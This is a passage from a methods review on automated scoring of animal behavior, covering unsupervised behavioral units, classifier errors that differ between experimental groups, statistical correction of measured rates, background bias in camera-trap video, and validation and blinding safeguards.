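The camera can affect the number of behavioral units found as much as the settings do. Hsu and Yttri filmed one session from above and below at the same time. B-SOiD found 11 groups of behavior from below but only eight from above, where it combined high and low rears into one group. Weinreb and colleagues found about 25 syllables with keypoints from an overhead camera and about 50 with a depth camera. When they used several cameras to locate keypoints in three dimensions, the single turning syllable split into three that differed in head position, and the single rearing syllable split into six. The timing of transitions between syllables changed much less. A count of 25 or 50 syllables should not be read as the size of a mouse's repertoire, because it depends partly on the equipment.

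### Naming the units

An unsupervised program produces numbered units, so a researcher who wants to report that a drug reduced grooming has to decide which numbers correspond to grooming, usually by watching examples. Hsu and Yttri write that their clusters "easily mapped onto established ethological names", and they sorted the clusters under the headings of an existing mouse ethogram. Their results therefore use human categories, although the program found the units without them.

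Behavioral units often do not match names one to one, and the names can matter. *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury*, a 2026 paper on injured mice, links keypoint-MoSeq's syllables 14 and 22 to grooming, and syllables 0, 1, 4 and 19 to accelerating forward. Between one and six weeks after injury, syllable 22 was significantly less frequent than in the control group (p = 0.0383), but syllable 14 does not appear among the significant decreases.

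Whether such a result means "less grooming" depends on how the researcher combines the syllables. Suppose syllables 22 and 14 are both grooming, and syllable 22 falls from 10 seconds to 6 while syllable 14 rises from 10 seconds to 14. Total grooming has not changed, but a researcher who labeled only syllable 22 "grooming" would report a 40% drop. A researcher who names the syllables after seeing which ones changed can unknowingly choose the grouping that fits the hypothesis.

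A fixed rule can match clusters to labels instead. To compare B-SOiD with a supervised classifier, *DeepEthogram, a machine learning pipeline for supervised behavior classification from raw pixels* matches each human label to whichever of B-SOiD's 11 clusters coincided with it most often. The rule prevents researchers from choosing names to suit the result, but the names still come from human labels.

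### Whether different methods find the same units

These programs can divide the same recording differently, which would be surprising if they all discovered natural units of behavior. Weinreb and colleagues ran keypoint-MoSeq, B-SOiD, VAME and MotionMapper on the same keypoints. The median unit lasted about 400 milliseconds with keypoint-MoSeq and between 33 and 100 milliseconds with the other three. During a single rear, keypoint-MoSeq usually switched units twice, once as the mouse went up and once as it came down, while B-SOiD switched five to ten times.

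The researchers tried many settings for the other programs, but those programs' transitions still lined up poorly with abrupt changes in movement. In separate recordings, dopamine in the striatum usually rose at the start of keypoint-MoSeq's syllables but was flat at the start of the other programs' units. This supports keypoint-MoSeq's timing with a measurement that did not come from the video. But all four programs captured basic features of movement about equally well.

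In *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior*, Mlost, Dawli and colleagues (2025) similarly compared four programs developed by other groups. They filmed 56 mice in an open arena for ten minutes each and gave every program the same 11 keypoints. The programs were B-SOiD, keypoint-MoSeq, VAME and BFA. BFA also uses the mouse's distance from the edge of the arena.

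| Program | Units found | Median duration | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-SOiD | 12 | 0.44 seconds | Joint highest |
| Keypoint-MoSeq | 24 | 0.72 seconds | Joint highest |
| BFA | 25 | 0.68 seconds | Third |
| VAME | 40 | 0.46 seconds | Lowest |

The paper's methods section gives a shorter median duration for keypoint-MoSeq, 0.52 seconds. Mlost and colleagues chose the number of units for VAME partly by eye. They first had it find 100 units and saw that roughly 40 to 50 appeared regularly, then watched videos of the results with 40 and with 50 and chose 40.

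Mlost and colleagues based their measure of agreement on the Rand index, which compares two ways of grouping the same frames. The index is the fraction of all pairs of frames on which the groupings agree, meaning that both put the two frames together or both keep them apart. Suppose a person labels four frames groom, groom, walk, walk, and a program assigns them to units 1, 1, 2 and 3. Of the six pairs, the groupings disagree only on the pair of walking frames, so the index is 5/6, or 0.83. Mlost's team used a modified version that corrects for chance agreement, because in their simulations most other measures gave high scores to inaccurate results that had many clusters.

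The human labels covered only 3,000 frames, or about two minutes of video from three mice. Judging programs by their agreement with these labels also favors those that divide behavior the way people do, even though the methods are meant to avoid human categories. The programs ranked differently on the silhouette score, which uses no human labels and is high when the members of a cluster are close to one another and far from other clusters. B-SOiD scored highest and keypoint-MoSeq lowest. Mlost and colleagues expected this, because B-SOiD looks for well-separated clusters and keypoint-MoSeq looks for sequences of movement.

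Mlost and colleagues did not compare how well the programs detected rearing, because the programs had no common "rearing" unit. Four of VAME's units contained rearing, but only two consisted purely of it. Two of B-SOiD's units contained it, and one was clearly rearing. The team concluded that choosing which units to include would introduce subjective bias.

### Whether the units are stable

The same program can also give different results each time it runs on the same data. Keypoint-MoSeq starts from random numbers, and Weinreb and colleagues found that different starting numbers led it to divide the data slightly differently. They recommend running it several times and choosing one run using a score that favors results similar to the others. A researcher can also repeat the analysis with the results of each run to see whether the conclusion changes.

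Differences between laboratories are larger. B-SOiD's median unit lasted no more than 100 milliseconds in Weinreb and colleagues' recordings and 440 milliseconds in Mlost and colleagues', although both teams set the minimum cluster size at 0.5% to 1%. The teams used different mice, cameras and keypoints, and Mlost's team removed uncertain keypoints and filled the gaps before running B-SOiD. Any of these could have contributed, and neither paper includes a test to determine which did.

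Researchers can reduce such differences by training a model once and applying it to new recordings. Mlost and colleagues found keypoint-MoSeq the easiest to reuse, while VAME has no built-in way to apply its units to new data. A reused model, like a shared classifier, carries over the choices of whoever trained it.

Laboratories can also adjust one program to resemble another. In *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy*, a study of mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, a separate laboratory ran keypoint-MoSeq on videos already analyzed with VAME. It set κ at 10,000 so that the syllables would be about as long as VAME's units. Matching the durations makes the two sets of results easier to compare, but the similar durations aren't evidence that the programs found the same units. Luxem and colleagues call for more comparisons between video analysis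 methods. These would be most informative if each team fixed its settings without seeing the other's results.

### What leaving out labels does for bias

Nemati and Whiteway (2025) argue in *Beyond the algorithmic oracle*, an essay on machine learning in behavioral neuroscience, that unsupervised methods can encode the human assumptions they are supposed to bypass. They say that when researchers decide which features to extract and where one behavior ends and another begins, they rely on theories about what behavior is. They want researchers to treat the programs as "interpretive instruments" instead of sources of ground truth. The κ setting supports their argument, because a researcher who expects 400-millisecond units can adjust κ until the program produces them.

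An assumption about how mice move in general is different from an expectation about one group of mice. Weinreb and colleagues recorded mice in an empty cage or in one with bedding, chew sticks and a transparent shelter, then fitted a single model to all the recordings. The model identified 39 syllables, 21 of which differed in frequency between the two environments. If the environment had no effect, 39 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two significant differences on average.

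The model received only coordinates, with no label for the type of cage. If the researchers expected more digging in the furnished cage, that expectation could not make the model more likely to assign a doubtful frame from that cage to the syllable they named "stop and dig". Blind coding gives the same protection but needs a second person to hide the codes. Hsu and Yttri's claim is largely right if "user bias" means this kind of favoritism during scoring, but the user still influences the units.

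The protection can fail once the researcher sees the results. A researcher who tries several values of κ, or fits the model 20 times, could keep the version that shows the expected difference between groups, much as they might readjust a threshold for freezing. Weinreb and colleagues' score for choosing among runs helps because it doesn't depend on the groups, but only if the researcher follows it.

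Jurek and colleagues' claim is harder to defend because it concerns interpretation. The program assigns individual frames to syllables without human judgment, but interpretation begins when a person watches a syllable, such as syllable 14, and calls it grooming.

Nemati and Whiteway recommend involving human observers more, particularly in reviewing video to see how a program divides movement. They point out that an experienced observer may see an interesting difference between individuals in what an algorithm treats as noise. Weinreb and colleagues acknowledge that keypoint-MoSeq may miss very rare behaviors that a supervised classifier could detect. If a drug caused brief seizures that made up 0.2% of a mouse's behavior, an analysis that discards syllables below 0.5% could leave them out. A person watching the video might notice the seizures at once, but would have to be blind to the treatment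 to avoid bias.

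## Errors that differ between the groups compared

A classifier scores blind because it receives video or coordinates but not the list of treatments. It can still make more mistakes in one group than in the other if the groups move differently, look different or live in different places. Epidemiologists call this differential error. It can make groups that behave identically appear different, or hide a real difference, even if nobody expected either result.

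### Equal errors shrink a difference

Two numbers describe how often a scorer is wrong: its recall, R, and its specificity, S, which is the share of non-instances that it correctly leaves unmarked. If an animal shows a behavior in a fraction p of the video frames, the scorer will report a rate of

m = Rp + (1 − S)(1 − p)

The formula's first term is the real behavior the scorer detects, and the second is its false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for medical tests, where recall is called sensitivity. The formula holds for any scorer that answers yes or no, including a language model that judges another model's text.

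Suppose control mice groom in 10% of frames and treated mice in 20%, and a classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups. In 1,000 frames of a control mouse, it detects 90 of the 100 grooming frames and wrongly marks 45 of the other 900 as grooming, so it reports 13.5%. In 1,000 frames of a treated mouse, it detects 180 of 200 and wrongly marks 40 of 800, so it reports 22%. Both figures are too high, and the measured difference between the groups is 8.5 percentage points instead of 10.

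When the errors are equal in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by R + S − 1, which is 0.85 here. As long as that number is positive, equal errors can't reverse a difference or create one. They do make a real effect harder to detect, and they distort ratios. For example, the treated mice groom twice as much as the controls but appear to groom only 1.6 times as much.

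A mediocre classifier can therefore still be useful. *Moving towards more holistic machine learning-based approaches for classification problems*, a 2025 preprint, reports that expected biological patterns can be detected even when a model's F1 is only 60% to 70%. It recommends running a model on unlabelled data to test hypotheses whose outcomes researchers can anticipate. This is a sensible way to check whether the model detects real patterns, but a model whose errors happened to favor the anticipated outcome would also pass.

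### Unequal errors create one

Suppose that both groups groom in 10% of frames and that the classifier's recall is 0.90 in both, but its specificity is 0.98 for the controls and 0.92 for the treated mice.

| In 1,000 frames | Controls | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Real grooming | 100 | 100 |
| Grooming detected | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 18 | 72 |
| Measured rate | 10.8% | 16.2% |

The treated mice appear to groom 50% more than the controls, even though both groups groom the same amount. Filming more mice would not correct this error.

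A perfectly consistent program can produce this result. Suppose it mistakes half of each mouse's scratching frames for grooming and makes no other false alarms. The controls scratch in 36 of their 900 non-grooming frames, which gives 18 false alarms. The drug makes the treated mice itch, so they scratch in 144 frames, which gives 72. The program treats scratching the same way in both groups, but specificity is an average over all non-grooming frames, and the drug has increased the share of those frames that show scratching.

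Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. With the two groups combined, the classifier's precision is 67% and its recall is 90%. Both would be the same if its specificity were 0.95 in each group, and the two measured rates would then be equal.

When a behavior is uncommon, a gap in specificity biases the comparison far more than an equal gap in recall, because false alarms can occur in many more frames than misses can. At a true rate of 10%, the six-point gap in specificity adds 5.4 points to the treated group's score, while a six-point gap in recall would change it by only 0.6 points.

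Unequal errors can also hide an effect. If the drug really cut grooming from 10% of frames to 4%, and the specificities stayed as in the table, the treated mice would score 11.3% against the controls' 10.8%. The researcher would probably conclude that the drug had no effect. Luyten and colleagues' freezing software also erred unequally, scoring about eight points too high in one chamber and almost correctly in the other.

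*Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a paper mainly about disagreement among language models, simulates a drug trial in which three imaginary annotators label side effects. The drug's true effect is a regression coefficient of 1.0. The first annotator makes random errors, and the resulting estimate is 0.62. The second and third are more accurate overall, but the second misses side effects only in the treatment group and the third only in the control group. Their labels give estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, respectively. A researcher who chose the annotator with the best overall accuracy would therefore have got a less accurate estimate of the drug's effect than the first annotator's labels give.

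### Correcting the measured rate

A researcher who knows the recall and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (m + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. For the controls in the table, it gives (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.088 / 0.88 = 10%. For the treated mice, it gives 0.082 / 0.82, which is also 10%, so the correction removes the false difference.

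The correction has to use each group's own values of R and S. If the researcher used the average specificity of 0.95 for both groups, the corrected rates would be 6.8% and 13.2%. The false difference would grow from 5.4 points to 6.4, because dividing by R + S − 1 enlarges any difference, whether or not it is real.

To check whether a classifier's errors differ between the groups, a person has to label some frames from each group. The frames that show the behavior give the classifier's recall, and the frames that don't show it give the specificity. The simplest plan is to choose frames at random, regardless of how the classifier labeled them. Reviewing only the classifier's detections shows its precision but not how much of the behavior it missed.

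How many labels this takes depends on how precise the answer needs to be. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[m(1 − m)/n + R(1 − R)p²/a + S(1 − S)(1 − p)²/b] / (R + S − 1)²

where n is the number of frames the classifier scored, a is the number of labelled frames that show the behavior, and b is the number that don't. With hours of video, the first term nearly vanishes and the labels supply almost all of the uncertainty. For the treated mice in the example, 100 labelled frames would leave a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points on a rate of 10%. With 1,000 frames it would be about 1.1 points. These figures assume independent frames, so a thousand frames in a row from one video would be worth far fewer.

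A small set of labels can leave a lot of uncertainty in the corrected estimate. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. They corrected this to 2.4% using sensitivity and specificity from another study, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

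The correction sometimes gives an impossible result, which is a useful warning. If a classifier with an assumed specificity of 0.95 labels 3% of frames as grooming, the corrected rate is below zero, because false alarms alone should have produced about 5%. Unless the shortfall is due to chance, the specificity was probably measured on animals unlike those in the study.

That makes it risky to borrow the figures published with a classifier. *Refining Accelerometer‐Based Animal Behaviour Classifications With Sequence‐Informed Post‐Processing* notes that the performance of classifiers that use animal-worn motion sensors nearly always declines on new individuals. Edwards and colleagues suspect that a lack of suitable figures is the largest barrier to using the correction. Without labels, a researcher can at least try a range of plausible values and see whether the difference between groups remains.

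More elaborate corrections estimate the behavior and the scorer's errors together. Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2025), in *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*, did this for software that identifies who is speaking in long recordings of young children. They found that errors by both the most widely used commercial system and a slightly more accurate open-source one could significantly distort results, such as the estimated effect of having siblings on the speech a child hears.

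### Fly classifiers trained on one kind of pair

The scratching mice are hypothetical, but Leng, Wohl and colleagues found the same kind of error in classifiers for fruit flies (*Quantifying influence of human choice on the automated detection of Drosophila behavior*, 2020). They studied wing extensions, in which a courting male holds out one wing, and two forms of attack: lunges, which occur between males, and headbutts, mostly between females.

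The first step was to measure how well people agreed. Two observers from a group of four trained scientists independently scored each film. The films covered 30 pairs of flies and ran for about 534 minutes in all. The observers had first looked at sample frames together to agree on what counted as each behavior. Even so, 30.1% of the wing extensions, 27.6% of the lunges and 34.0% of the headbutts were marked by only one of the two observers. The test of agreement was lenient, because two bouts matched if they overlapped by a single frame, or 17 milliseconds. The attacks are easy to miss, since a typical lunge lasts 83 milliseconds.

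The observers also rated their confidence in each bout from 1 ("maybe") to 3 ("definitely"), and the researchers added the two ratings. They then trained classifiers in JAABA on other pairs of flies and ran them on the observers' films. The classifiers' recall depended heavily on how confident the observers had been.

| Behavior | Recall, combined confidence 4 to 6 | Recall, combined confidence 1 to 3 |
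|---|---|---|
| Wing extension | 96.0% | 31.5% |
| Lunge | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Headbutt | 87.9% | 64.3% |

So a classifier's recall varies with the proportion of movements that are clear. Suppose two groups of males each make 100 wing extensions. In the control group, 80 are clear and 20 are doubtful, but a mutation makes the other group's movements weaker, so only 50 are clear. At the recall rates in the table, the classifier would find about 83 wing extensions in the controls and 64 in the mutants.

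Leng and colleagues think the doubtful bouts reflect real variation in how flies move, not just observer carelessness. The classifiers learned from yes-or-no labels, yet they tended to give lower confidence scores to the bouts that people doubted. The researchers add that a weak lunge may still matter to the fly it targets, and suggest weighting each bout by its confidence score instead of discarding the low-scoring ones.

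They also watched every bout that a classifier had marked but neither observer had. Of the wing-extension classifier's 49 apparent false alarms, 11 were real wing extensions that both observers had missed. Five of these came from pairs of males and six from pairs of mutants with altered sexual behavior. None came from ordinary male-female pairs, where wing extension is most common. Observers who don't expect courtship may be slower to notice it, but 11 bouts are too few to show that this happened. If it did, the ground-truth labels would contain a differential error, and a correction based on them would carry that error into the result.

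In the main experiment, Leng and colleagues varied which flies they used to train the classifiers. A wing-extension classifier trained only on male-female pairs detected about as many real wing extensions as one trained on every kind of pair, but its precision was only 64.5%. Most of the extra false positives came from films of two males. Males often flick their wings quickly at each other, and the classifier counted this movement as courtship. Its training data contained few examples of the movement, if any.

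A lunge classifier trained only on pairs of males had a precision of 76.3%. Its extra errors came from male-female pairs, where it mostly mistook attempts to copulate for lunges. Adding 1,927 frames of male-female pairs, all labelled "not lunge", to the training data removed nearly all of those false positives, but the classifier also began to miss more of the less obvious lunges between males. Adding pairs of females as well limited the increase in missed lunges.

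The improvement came from the variety of the training frames, not their number. When Leng and colleagues randomly discarded 95% of the full lunge training set but kept its mix of pairs, precision stayed about the same. The classifier was more precise when trained on roughly 570 varied frames than on 7,921 frames of only males.

Both narrowly trained classifiers had precision and recall comparable to those of the fully trained versions when the researchers tested them on the kind of pair they had learned from. A laboratory that studies courtship would naturally train and test a classifier on males with females. If it then used the classifier to find out whether a mutation makes males court other males, the classifier would count wing flicks as courtship, and the laboratory would overstate how much the males court each other. If the mutation made males flick their wings more, the laboratory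 could report a change in courtship that never happened.

Headbutts fit this pattern less well. The headbutt classifiers made most of their false alarms in pairs of females, which headbutt the most, but training on other kinds of pairs still improved the classifiers.

*Is variation in female aggressiveness across Drosophila species associated with reproductive potential?* used classifiers built for one species of fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, to compare aggression in eight species. The classifiers were less accurate in some species than in others. In cases that were clear to a human viewer, they were more likely to miss a headbutt than to report one that had not occurred, so the paper describes its aggression scores as probable underestimates. If the underestimate is larger for some species than for others, it can change their ranking instead of just making every score conservative.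 A species whose headbutts look least like those of *melanogaster* may appear the most peaceful. The tracking was good for all eight species, so the paper suggests that the differences in accuracy may come from differences in the movements themselves.

Many published checks could not detect problems of this sort. *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models*, a review of classifiers based on motion sensors, found that 94 of 119 papers had not tested their models in a way that could reveal overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. As the review notes, readers can't tell whether the models in those 94 papers were overfitted.

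### Mice with cables on their heads

Tracking can be equally accurate for groups that differ. Neuroscientists often compare mice that carry a head-mounted device, usually attached to a cable, with mice that carry nothing. The device hides part of the head and may change how the mouse moves, so it is an obvious possible cause of tracking errors that differ between the groups.

Segalin and colleagues tested MARS on 1.66 hours of video of mice with cabled devices. Its precision and recall differed from those on their first set of test videos. But when they compared individual videos and accounted for average bout length, they found no difference between mice with and without a cable. They concluded that the devices did not impair the classifiers.

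The training videos probably explain much of this. About 4 of the 6.95 hours came from mice with a cable attached, so the classifiers had learned from mice with and without cables. This fits what Leng and colleagues found when they varied their training pairs. However, the test set was small, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

The result after adjusting for bout length suggests that the cable itself did not cause the lower accuracy. But MARS, like the human annotators, scored lower on videos with short bouts. If one group has shorter bouts, as the BTBR mice did, the classifier will still agree less with people on that group.

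Timing errors can bias the result if they tend to go in one direction. If a classifier is as likely to start a bout two frames early as two frames late, the errors cancel out and the total time is about right. If it always starts two frames late, it loses 20% of a 10-frame bout but only 2% of a 100-frame bout. The group with shorter bouts would then appear to spend less time on the behavior even if its true total were the same.

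### Classifiers that learn the background

Outside the laboratory, groups often live in different places, and a classifier that works directly on video may learn to recognize the place as well as the animal. Wildlife researchers first ran into this problem when identifying species with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by movement. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) recounts how Beery, Van Horn and Perona found that software was much less accurate at new locations than tests on new images from the cameras it was trained on had suggested. The software had learned to use the background, which stays largely the same across images from a fixed camera.

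The penguin detector in *Detection and Identification of Penguins Using Appearance and Motion Features* (2026) often failed when a penguin appeared against a background unlike those in the training video. A version that also used motion found a moving penguin in such a place but still missed stationary penguins there. If researchers used a detector like this to compare a restless group with a calm one, it could undercount the calm group.

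Detecting an animal is simpler than recognizing its behavior. In *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the background alone can reveal about behavior. They collected 5,070 camera-trap videos of wild chimpanzees, each 15 seconds long, from 389 camera locations in 14 national parks across six African countries. They paired each with an empty video from the same camera, usually recorded within an hour. Volunteers on the website Chimp&See had labelled the chimpanzees' behavior, and experts grouped these labels into 14 classes.

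The researchers trained one set of neural networks on the chimpanzee videos and another on the empty videos. They gave each empty video the labels of its paired chimpanzee video, so a network might learn "feeding" from a termite mound with no chimpanzee in view. They tested both sets on videos with chimpanzees, once using camera locations shared with the training videos and once using only new locations. For comparison, a dummy program guessed based only on how common each behavior was.

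The table gives the results for MViT-V2, the most accurate network overall when trained on chimpanzee videos. The measure is mean average precision, the average of the precision scores for the 14 classes, which has a maximum of 100.

| Training material | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with a chimpanzee | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| Empty videos | 32.7 | 24.0 |
| No images | 14.7 | 14.9 |

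Brookes and colleagues report that networks trained on empty scenes reached about 65% of the performance of those trained on chimpanzees. This figure slightly overstates the background's contribution, because a program that uses no images already scores nearly 15. Relative to that program's score, training on empty scenes improved MViT-V2 about half as much as training on chimpanzee videos did at familiar cameras, and slightly less than half as much at new ones. The weakest of the three networks did no better at new cameras after training on chimpanzees (18.1) than after training on empty scenes (18.3).

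These numbers show that the scenery contains a lot of information about behavior, but not that a network trained on chimpanzee videos relies on it, since such a network could in principle learn from the animal alone. The drop in its score at new cameras, from 51.5 to 35.3, suggests that it relies partly on the place, though new sites can also differ in light, vegetation, or the chimpanzees' distance from the camera.

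The background can help identify behavior. Chimpanzees climb where there are trees and travel along paths, and a person guessing at a blurry video would use the same clues. But relying on the background can distort comparisons between places or over time. Suppose the chimpanzees at one termite mound stop fishing for termites and only rest there. A classifier that reports feeding whenever it detects a mound would show no change. If one park's cameras faced more mounds than another's, the classifier would also report more feeding in that park, even if chimpanzees fed equally often in both.

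To reduce this reliance, Brookes and colleagues had the network process both videos in a pair and subtracted its internal description of the empty scene from its description of the scene with the chimpanzee. They subtracted all of the background at the start of training and gradually reduced the amount to zero, so the finished network does not need an empty video. At new cameras, this raised MViT-V2's score from 35.3 to 39.0. A convolutional network (an older design) that analyzes several frames together rose from 30.9 to 36.3. But MViT-V2 still scored 53.8 at familiar cameras, so most of the gap between familiar and new cameras remained.

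That convolutional network did even better at new cameras, scoring 39.2, when the researchers gave it the background as extra information instead of subtracting it. This version is the better choice for classifying a single video, but it could be worse for comparing two parks, because its predictions may depend more on the scenery. The paper reports accuracy but not the error in each site's estimated rate of behavior, so it doesn't show whether the comparison would be worse.

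Classifiers that work from keypoints are less prone to this problem because coordinates leave out most of the scenery, but they can still learn to associate a behavior with a location. The features that MARS calculates include each mouse's position in the image and its distance from the nearest wall. If the mice in the training videos had fought mostly near the walls, the attack classifier could have learned to label contact there as attack more readily than contact in the middle of the cage. A drug that made mice anxious, and so kept them close to the walls, might then appear to make them aggressive.

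## Validating and blinding an automated scorer

Researchers usually validate an automated scorer by reporting how closely its output agrees with a person's. If the behavior is rare, agreement can be high even when the scorer is useless, and a single figure for the whole experiment can't show whether the errors fall mostly in one group.

### What an agreement figure shows

The simplest measure is accuracy, the percentage of frames on which the program and the person agree. If a behavior fills 5% of frames, a program that never reports it still agrees with the person on the other 95%. Yet 31 of the 119 papers on animal-worn motion sensors reviewed in *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models* reported only accuracy.

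Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer marks the behavior. The person marks it in 5% of frames and the program in none, so by chance they would both mark it in 0.05 × 0 = 0% of frames and both leave it unmarked in 0.95 × 1 = 95%. The total, 95%, equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

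Suppose a better program scores 1,000 frames, of which the person has marked 50. The program marks 60 frames, including 40 of the person's. They agree on those 40 and on the 930 that neither marked, or 97% of the frames. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.6%, so kappa is 0.074 / 0.104, or 0.71. The two programs differ by only two points in percentage agreement, but by much more in kappa.

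Kappa also depends on how common the behavior is, which makes it hard to compare between studies. If the better program kept the same recall (80%) and false-alarm rate (about 2% of the other frames), but the behavior filled only 1% of frames, its kappa would drop to 0.40.

A program with a good kappa can also produce a false result. Suppose half of the 1,000 frames come from control mice and half from treated mice, and the person marked the behavior in 25 frames from each group. The program misses five of those frames in each group, but all 20 of its false alarms are in the treated mice. It therefore reports the behavior in 4% of the control frames and 8% of the treated frames, although the groups don't differ. The overall kappa is still 0.71. Calculating kappa separately for each group would reveal the problem, because it is 0.88 for the controls and 0.59 for the treated mice. Researchers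 can also use the labels from each group to calculate the recall and specificity needed to correct the measured rates.

### Whether automation changes the findings

Most researchers care more about whether manual and automated scoring lead to the same conclusion than about whether they agree on every frame. To check whether the conclusions match, they can score the same videos both ways and run the same analysis on each set of scores.

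*Reproducibility via coordinated standardization* (Arroyo-Araujo, Graf and colleagues, 2019) describes a study run at three sites: the University of Groningen, Pfizer and Roche. Noldus, which makes the EthoVision tracking software, also took part. The study used rats that lack the gene *Shank2*, a model of autism in which the animals are hyperactive and run in circles. Each site tested 12 of these knockout rats and 12 normal ones. Every rat received a saline injection and three doses of a drug, a week apart, and spent half an hour in a test chamber after each injection. EthoVision scored the videos, and at each site an observer who did not know the rats' genotype or treatment scored ten minutes of each video.

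The software recorded more walking, rearing and circling than the observers did (p < 0.001 for all three). Several interactions also showed that the size of these differences varied with genotype, site or treatment.

The three sites had agreed on detailed criteria, but those for people and software were not equivalent. An observer started scoring walking when the center of the rat's body began to move. EthoVision counted any movement, however brief, if it calculated a more than 10% probability that the rat was walking. For circling, both used a turn of about 270 degrees, but the observer tracked the nose and the software tracked a line from the tail base to the center of the body. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues suggest that observers also ignored brief interruptions and so recorded one event where the software recorded several.

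The paper describes the treatment effects as comparable under the two methods, which is true of their direction. At all three sites, both methods showed that the knockout rats were more active and circled more, and that the drug reduced these behaviors more at higher doses.

It holds less well for the size of the effects. To compare these, the researchers expressed each score relative to the score after saline. The two methods then no longer differed significantly for circling, as expected if the software overcounted by a roughly constant proportion. For example, if the software counts 30 circles after saline and 15 after the drug, while a person counts 20 and 10, both methods show that the drug halved circling.

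The methods still differed on rearing at the two higher doses, where the software's relative scores were higher than the observers', so the drug appeared to suppress rearing less. For instance, if a person's count fell from 40 to 8 and the software's fell from 50 to 15, the reductions would be 80% and 70%. A researcher could use either method to test whether the drug works, but could not treat them as interchangeable when choosing a dose. The relative scores also can't show whether the methods agree on how much more active the knockouts are, because dividing by the saline scores removes that difference.

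Sturman, von Ziegler and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning-based behavioral analysis reaches human accuracy*, found cases in which the scoring method determined whether a result was statistically significant. In one, hand scoring showed a significant reduction in head dips after an injection of yohimbine, which causes anxiety (p = 0.004). A rule the researchers had written for DeepLabCut's coordinates also showed a significant reduction (p = 0.009), but EthoVision's count did not (p = 0.064).

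That contrast is weaker than it sounds because the study used only 12 mice, and p-values on either side of 0.05 do not show that the two methods gave different estimates of the drug's effect. A separate comparison gives better evidence of a fault in EthoVision's scoring. On videos of five mice, EthoVision's head-dip counts differed significantly from those of all three human raters, while the DeepLabCut rule's counts did not. Sturman and colleagues suspect that EthoVision defines head dips inappropriately.

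The researchers also compared DeepLabCut with a commercial system that locates a mouse from the infrared beams it interrupts. They used 59 mice, about half of which had been given new cage mates twice a week since weaning. These mice traveled significantly farther than the others in an open arena when tracked with DeepLabCut (p = 0.004 after adjustment for multiple tests), but the difference narrowly missed significance with the beam system (p = 0.053). With beams, a slight movement can shift the estimated center of the body a long way, which adds noise to the measured distance. The researchers calculated that a repeat experiment would need 20 animals per group with DeepLabCut and 60 with the beam system to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect. Both numbers assume that the effect is as large as it was in this sample, but they show that a less accurate scorer can increase the number of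 animals an experiment needs.

Sturman's team was testing its own method against commercial products. The researchers say they spent about the same time setting up each system and kept default settings where they could, so a more experienced user might get better results from the products. EthoVision did beat their hand-written rule at detecting when a mouse floats in a tank of water. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with one rater's, compared with 0.89 for the rule and 0.97 for a classifier trained on that rater's labels.

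The human standard came from three raters, whom an expert trained together until they agreed on what each behavior was. A rater whose scores later differed greatly from the others' was retrained, blinded again and allowed to rescore the videos. This probably produced better labels, but the raters' final agreement overstates how closely people agree the first time. Reporting the original scores as well would show how closely the raters agreed before any rescoring.

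### Safeguards and the faults they address

No single check covers every way in which human judgment can distort an automated result, so researchers need several.

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Hide each animal's group from the people who label video | Expectations about a group influence the labels |
| Train and test on video from every group | The scorer makes more errors in one group |
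| Use each animal for either training or testing, never both | The test makes the scorer look too accurate |
| Fix all settings before revealing the groups | Researchers adjust settings until the expected result appears |
| Have several people label the same test videos | One person's criterion passes for the truth |
| Publish the video, labels and code | Nobody else can find the mistakes |

Blinding has to cover every step at which a person judges what an animal did, including labelling the training and test videos, correcting the output by hand, and naming the units that an unsupervised program finds. Even a laboratory that adopts a shared classifier needs blind labelling, because its researchers' expectations can still influence the labels they use to check the classifier.

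Giving the video files random codes hides each animal's group unless the animal's appearance or behavior reveals it. In one multi-site mouse study, University at Albany's *Protocol Implementation* calls the testing "semi-blind", because the researchers identified mice by cage number instead of strain but could still see their coat color. In the *Shank2* study, a blind observer could probably guess that a rat running in circles was a knockout. Short clips from many animals in random order would give a labeller less evidence of the group than ten minutes of one rat. An animation of the keypoints would hide coat color, but it would also remove details that the labeller might need.

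Published guidance covers some of these safeguards better than others. Under ARRIVE, a general set of guidelines for reporting animal research, researchers should state who knew which animals were in which group at each stage of the experiment. Advice specific to automated scoring tends to focus on the software. Luxem and colleagues recommend labelling frames from the widest possible range of experimental conditions and writing a protocol for ambiguous cases, such as a hidden paw. Their best practices for experimenters cover storing files, documenting the equipment and sharing video, but not blind labelling.

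*DANCE* (2026), a protocol for scoring aggression and courtship in fruit flies, is stricter about definitions and testing. Before labelling anything, researchers must write down what the behavior looks like, how many frames it must last and how it differs from similar behaviors. They also set aside about 30% of the videos for testing, and record which ones before opening any in the labelling program. This prevents them from moving a video out of the test set once they see it is difficult.

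Several sources recommend putting all of an animal's video in either the training set or the test set, as Segalin and colleagues did with MARS. *Challenges of machine learning model validation using correlated behaviour data* recommends this split for a typical study of animal behavior, and *A benchmark for computational analysis of animal behavior, using animal-borne tags* uses it in its standard test.

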